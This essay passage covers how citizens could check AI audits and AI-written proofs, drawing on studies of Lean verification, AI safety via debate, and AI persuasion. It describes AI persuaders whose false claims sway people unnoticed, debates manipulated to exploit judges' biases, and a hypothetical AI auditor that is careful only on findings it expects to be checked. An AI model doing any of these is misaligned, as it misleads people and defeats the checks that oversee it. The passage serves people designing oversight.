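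Without a machine-checked proof, somebody has to read the paper, and even experts have struggled. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found a Lean proof for only one. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. She adds that experts can take years to review a long technical paper. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some of the unverified proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

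A Lean proof can be flawless and still not support a paper's claim. The computer confirms only that the proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, and that statement may not match the claim. For example, the paper may be about all even numbers while the typed statement covers only those up to 100. The pseudonymous developer gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, guards against this by keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and checking AI-written proofs against them. A person then has to read only the statements, which are usually far shorter than the proofs.

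The kerb invoice needs the same care. It may really show $90, but the city may have agreed to a higher price after the contractor hit rock. The resident has confirmed two numbers, but somebody who knows the contract still has to check whether they are the right ones to compare.

Lean also can't verify how OpenAI got its results. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the work. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. A reader who sees only the successes can't tell how reliable the model is, and it attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From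 An Unreleased Model*.

News reports overstated how thoroughly the results had been checked. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work, and that this was not an endorsement of the proofs. Engadget, however, wrote that the group had confirmed the results. Residents who learn about an audit from a headline could easily make the same mistake.

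OpenAI had been more careful in August, when it released results on ten problems and had its model write a Lean proof for each, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks that in October, too, OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. An audit office could follow that advice by immediately publishing the findings that cite a document and holding back the rest until a person has checked them.

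Some conclusions never become easy to check. Whether the contractor overcharged on purpose is a matter of judgement, and no single document can prove that there were no overcharges, even though one invoice can be enough to prove an overcharge.

### Two AI systems before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed a method for judging claims that are too complicated to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person decides which is right. The researchers hoped that it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one.

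Suppose the auditor uses an AI to argue that the kerbs cost too much, and the contractor's AI finds a signed order that raised the price. The auditor's AI then finds that the city signed the order three weeks after the contractor finished the work. The judge can check this by comparing two dates instead of reading 200,000 pages.

Early experiments were promising. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a story that the human judges hadn't read. The judges got 88% of the answers right, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote from the story, and software showed the judges which quotations were genuine, so part of the benefit may have come from evidence that was easy to check.

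Two experiments from October 2026 gave more mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared debate with procedures including group discussion and advice from one side only. It found mainly that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models correct theirs. The study planned for at least 200 human participants in ten groups, or only about 20 per group. If the result holds up, a council can't save time by having a cheap model judge the debate instead.

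*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested debates manipulated to exploit a bias in the judge's thinking. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, but there were only about a hundred of them, so they may have done no better or worse than chance. There was weak evidence that more confident judges were somewhat more likely to pick the side the bias favoured. Judges who had debating experience or already knew about the bias were no more accurate than the others. A councillor who feels sure after hearing two AI systems argue therefore has little reason to trust that feeling.

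Debate could also fail without manipulation. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more convincingly for positions they already hold. That helps the judge when the models are right, but when both share a false belief, the model assigned to defend the truth argues less convincingly. However, the judge was another AI model, and the study couldn't measure how often it reached the right answer.

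### When people believe AI too easily

A single AI system can be very convincing when nobody contradicts it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 19,000 text conversations with about 6,900 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

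AI shifted opinions more than any group of people did. It beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 percentage points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier studies that also found that AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, while the evidence on tailoring messages to the listener is mixed.

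A conversation can persuade people even if many of its factual claims are false. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could test, and found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Listeners barely noticed when claims were false. The correlation between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the speaker had made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

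The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. That left about 23 seconds for each claim, including the time to read it and reply. A resident who questions her delegate about an audit would be in a similar position, although the delegate would not, by default, be instructed to persuade her.

Five to ten months later, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid to have long conversations with strangers about policy, which few people do unprompted. Still, a council may vote on a settlement the day after its members read the audit, when the effect is strongest.

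Honest explanations can cause a milder form of this problem. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that people who saw an AI system's explanation were more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was correct. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even though the answers were no more accurate. Both studies used models that are now old, but the weakness they found is in how people respond to explanations.

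An audit office could limit its AI auditor's reports to one page and a dozen claims, each with a citation. Hackenburg's AI made about 12 claims per conversation when it was held to human length, and a careful reader might be able to check that many. An opposing AI system might also point out false claims that the reader would miss, but these experiments don't show how well that would work because nobody contradicted the persuaders.

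### Rival auditors and track records

Residents could also check whether several auditors agree, though agreement means less when the auditors' models tend to make the same errors. Disagreement is more informative, since at least one auditor must be wrong, and a person can start by checking the contracts on which the auditors disagree.

Residents could judge an auditor by its track record, much as people choose a builder or a doctor. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes tools that would show how reliable a source's past statements on a topic have been and attach a warning to sources with a bad record. Residents wouldn't need to understand accounting to see that courts had upheld 48 of an auditor's last 50 findings.

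An auditor needs a long time to build a good track record. One that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of being right 300 times in a row (0.99^300), so it takes around 300 correct findings in a row to be fairly sure that the error rate is below 1%. If the courts settle 20 cases a year, that takes 15 years, and the provider will have replaced the model many times by then.

Testing a new model on old cases with known answers is much faster than waiting for it to build a record on new ones, but the model may have read about the old cases during its training. An auditor can also earn a good record on small contracts and then fail on a large one, where somebody has more reason to mislead it. Courts rule only on what an auditor reported, so its record won't include the overcharges it missed.

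### Checking a random sample

A city can avoid most of the wait by having people re-check some of the findings in each audit. Suppose that 5% of the findings are false, and accountants check 60 of them at random. Each check has a 95% chance of turning up a correct finding, so the chance that at least one turns out to be false is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

| Share of findings that are false | Chance that 60 checks catch at least one |
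|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 20% | Almost 100% |

As with samples of the city agents' decisions, the number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of items. At half an hour each and $50 an hour, 60 checks cost $1,500. That is three times the price of a $500 audit but far less than the human investigation, and all the residents can rely on the result.

Somebody other than the auditor has to draw the sample, and only after the auditor has submitted the final report. Otherwise the auditor could be careful with only the 60 findings it expects people to check. The accountants should also look at the documents before they read the AI's reasoning, because people readily accept a fluent explanation. Residents still have to trust the accountants, but the city could draw the sample by public lottery and let anyone repeat a check.

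Checking a sample of an audit's findings shows how reliable the audit is, but it leaves most of the errors in place. If 20 of 400 findings are false, checking 60 at random will catch three on average. The other 17 will remain in the report as false accusations. The sample also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If three of the 60 prove false, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

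The biggest gap in this check is that it cannot detect problems the audit missed. Suppose the city has 10,000 contracts, 1,000 of which contain an overcharge, and the audit correctly flags 380 of those and wrongly flags 20 others. The accountants will conclude, correctly, that about 95% of the findings are sound. They will learn nothing about the other 620 overcharges, because they sampled only from the contracts the audit flagged.

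The city could also sample the 9,600 contracts that the audit cleared. About one in 15 of those hides an overcharge, so 60 checks would almost certainly find some. But confirming that a contract is clean means auditing it from scratch, which takes longer than looking up the invoice cited in a finding. If each audit takes 20 hours, the 60 checks cost $60,000, more than the original investigation. They would also almost certainly miss a single rare case, such as the $5 million overcharge. A cheaper way to estimate how much an auditor misses is to add known overcharges to the files, as an audit office could do to compare rival models, provided the added cases resemble the real ones.

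### Whether the public accepts AI checks

Community Notes, on the social media platform X, already puts some of these ideas into practice. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. In July 2025 X began a pilot that lets AI systems write notes too, but people still decide which ones appear.

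In *Supernotes* (2024), Soham De and colleagues had a language model combine several existing notes on a post into one. Participants preferred the combined note to the best existing one 75% of the time. This is encouraging for deliberation, because a note that both sides accept is hard to get. But readers were judging whether a note was helpful, and Hackenburg's participants felt they had learned a lot from false claims too. Raters who disagree politically may catch each other's slant but still miss an error that neither side knows enough to notice. They can also rate only so many notes, however many AI writes.

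AI fact-checks have worked less well when people received them directly. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues gave Americans fact-checks of news headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. Current models would make fewer of these mistakes, but that wouldn't help people recognise the ones that remain.

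Surveys suggest that people distrust AI but rely on it anyway. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. The survey covered AI in general, and people may be warier of an audit that accuses somebody of fraud.

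### How to tell whether trust is well placed

More trust in AI audits is an improvement only if the audits deserve it, so asking residents how much they trust them wouldn't settle the dispute. A better measure is the gap between how often residents accept correct findings and how often they accept false ones.

An audit office could test how well people tell correct audit findings from false ones. It would tell volunteers that some reports contain mistakes, then randomly give each volunteer a plain AI report, a report with cited invoices, a debate between two AI systems, or a report with the results of a random re-check. Suppose people accept 80% of the correct findings and 70% of the false ones in the plain report, but 75% of the correct findings and 25% of the false ones when they can look up the invoices. The invoices would have reduced people's trust overall but made them much better at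 telling which findings were correct.

If some affordable procedure produced a gap that wide between belief in true findings and belief in false ones for ordinary contracts, the optimists could fairly claim that citizens can use AI audits without being experts. If every procedure raised belief in both, cheap audits would mainly make residents easier to convince. Some of the reports should also leave out the largest overcharge, to test whether anyone asks what is missing.
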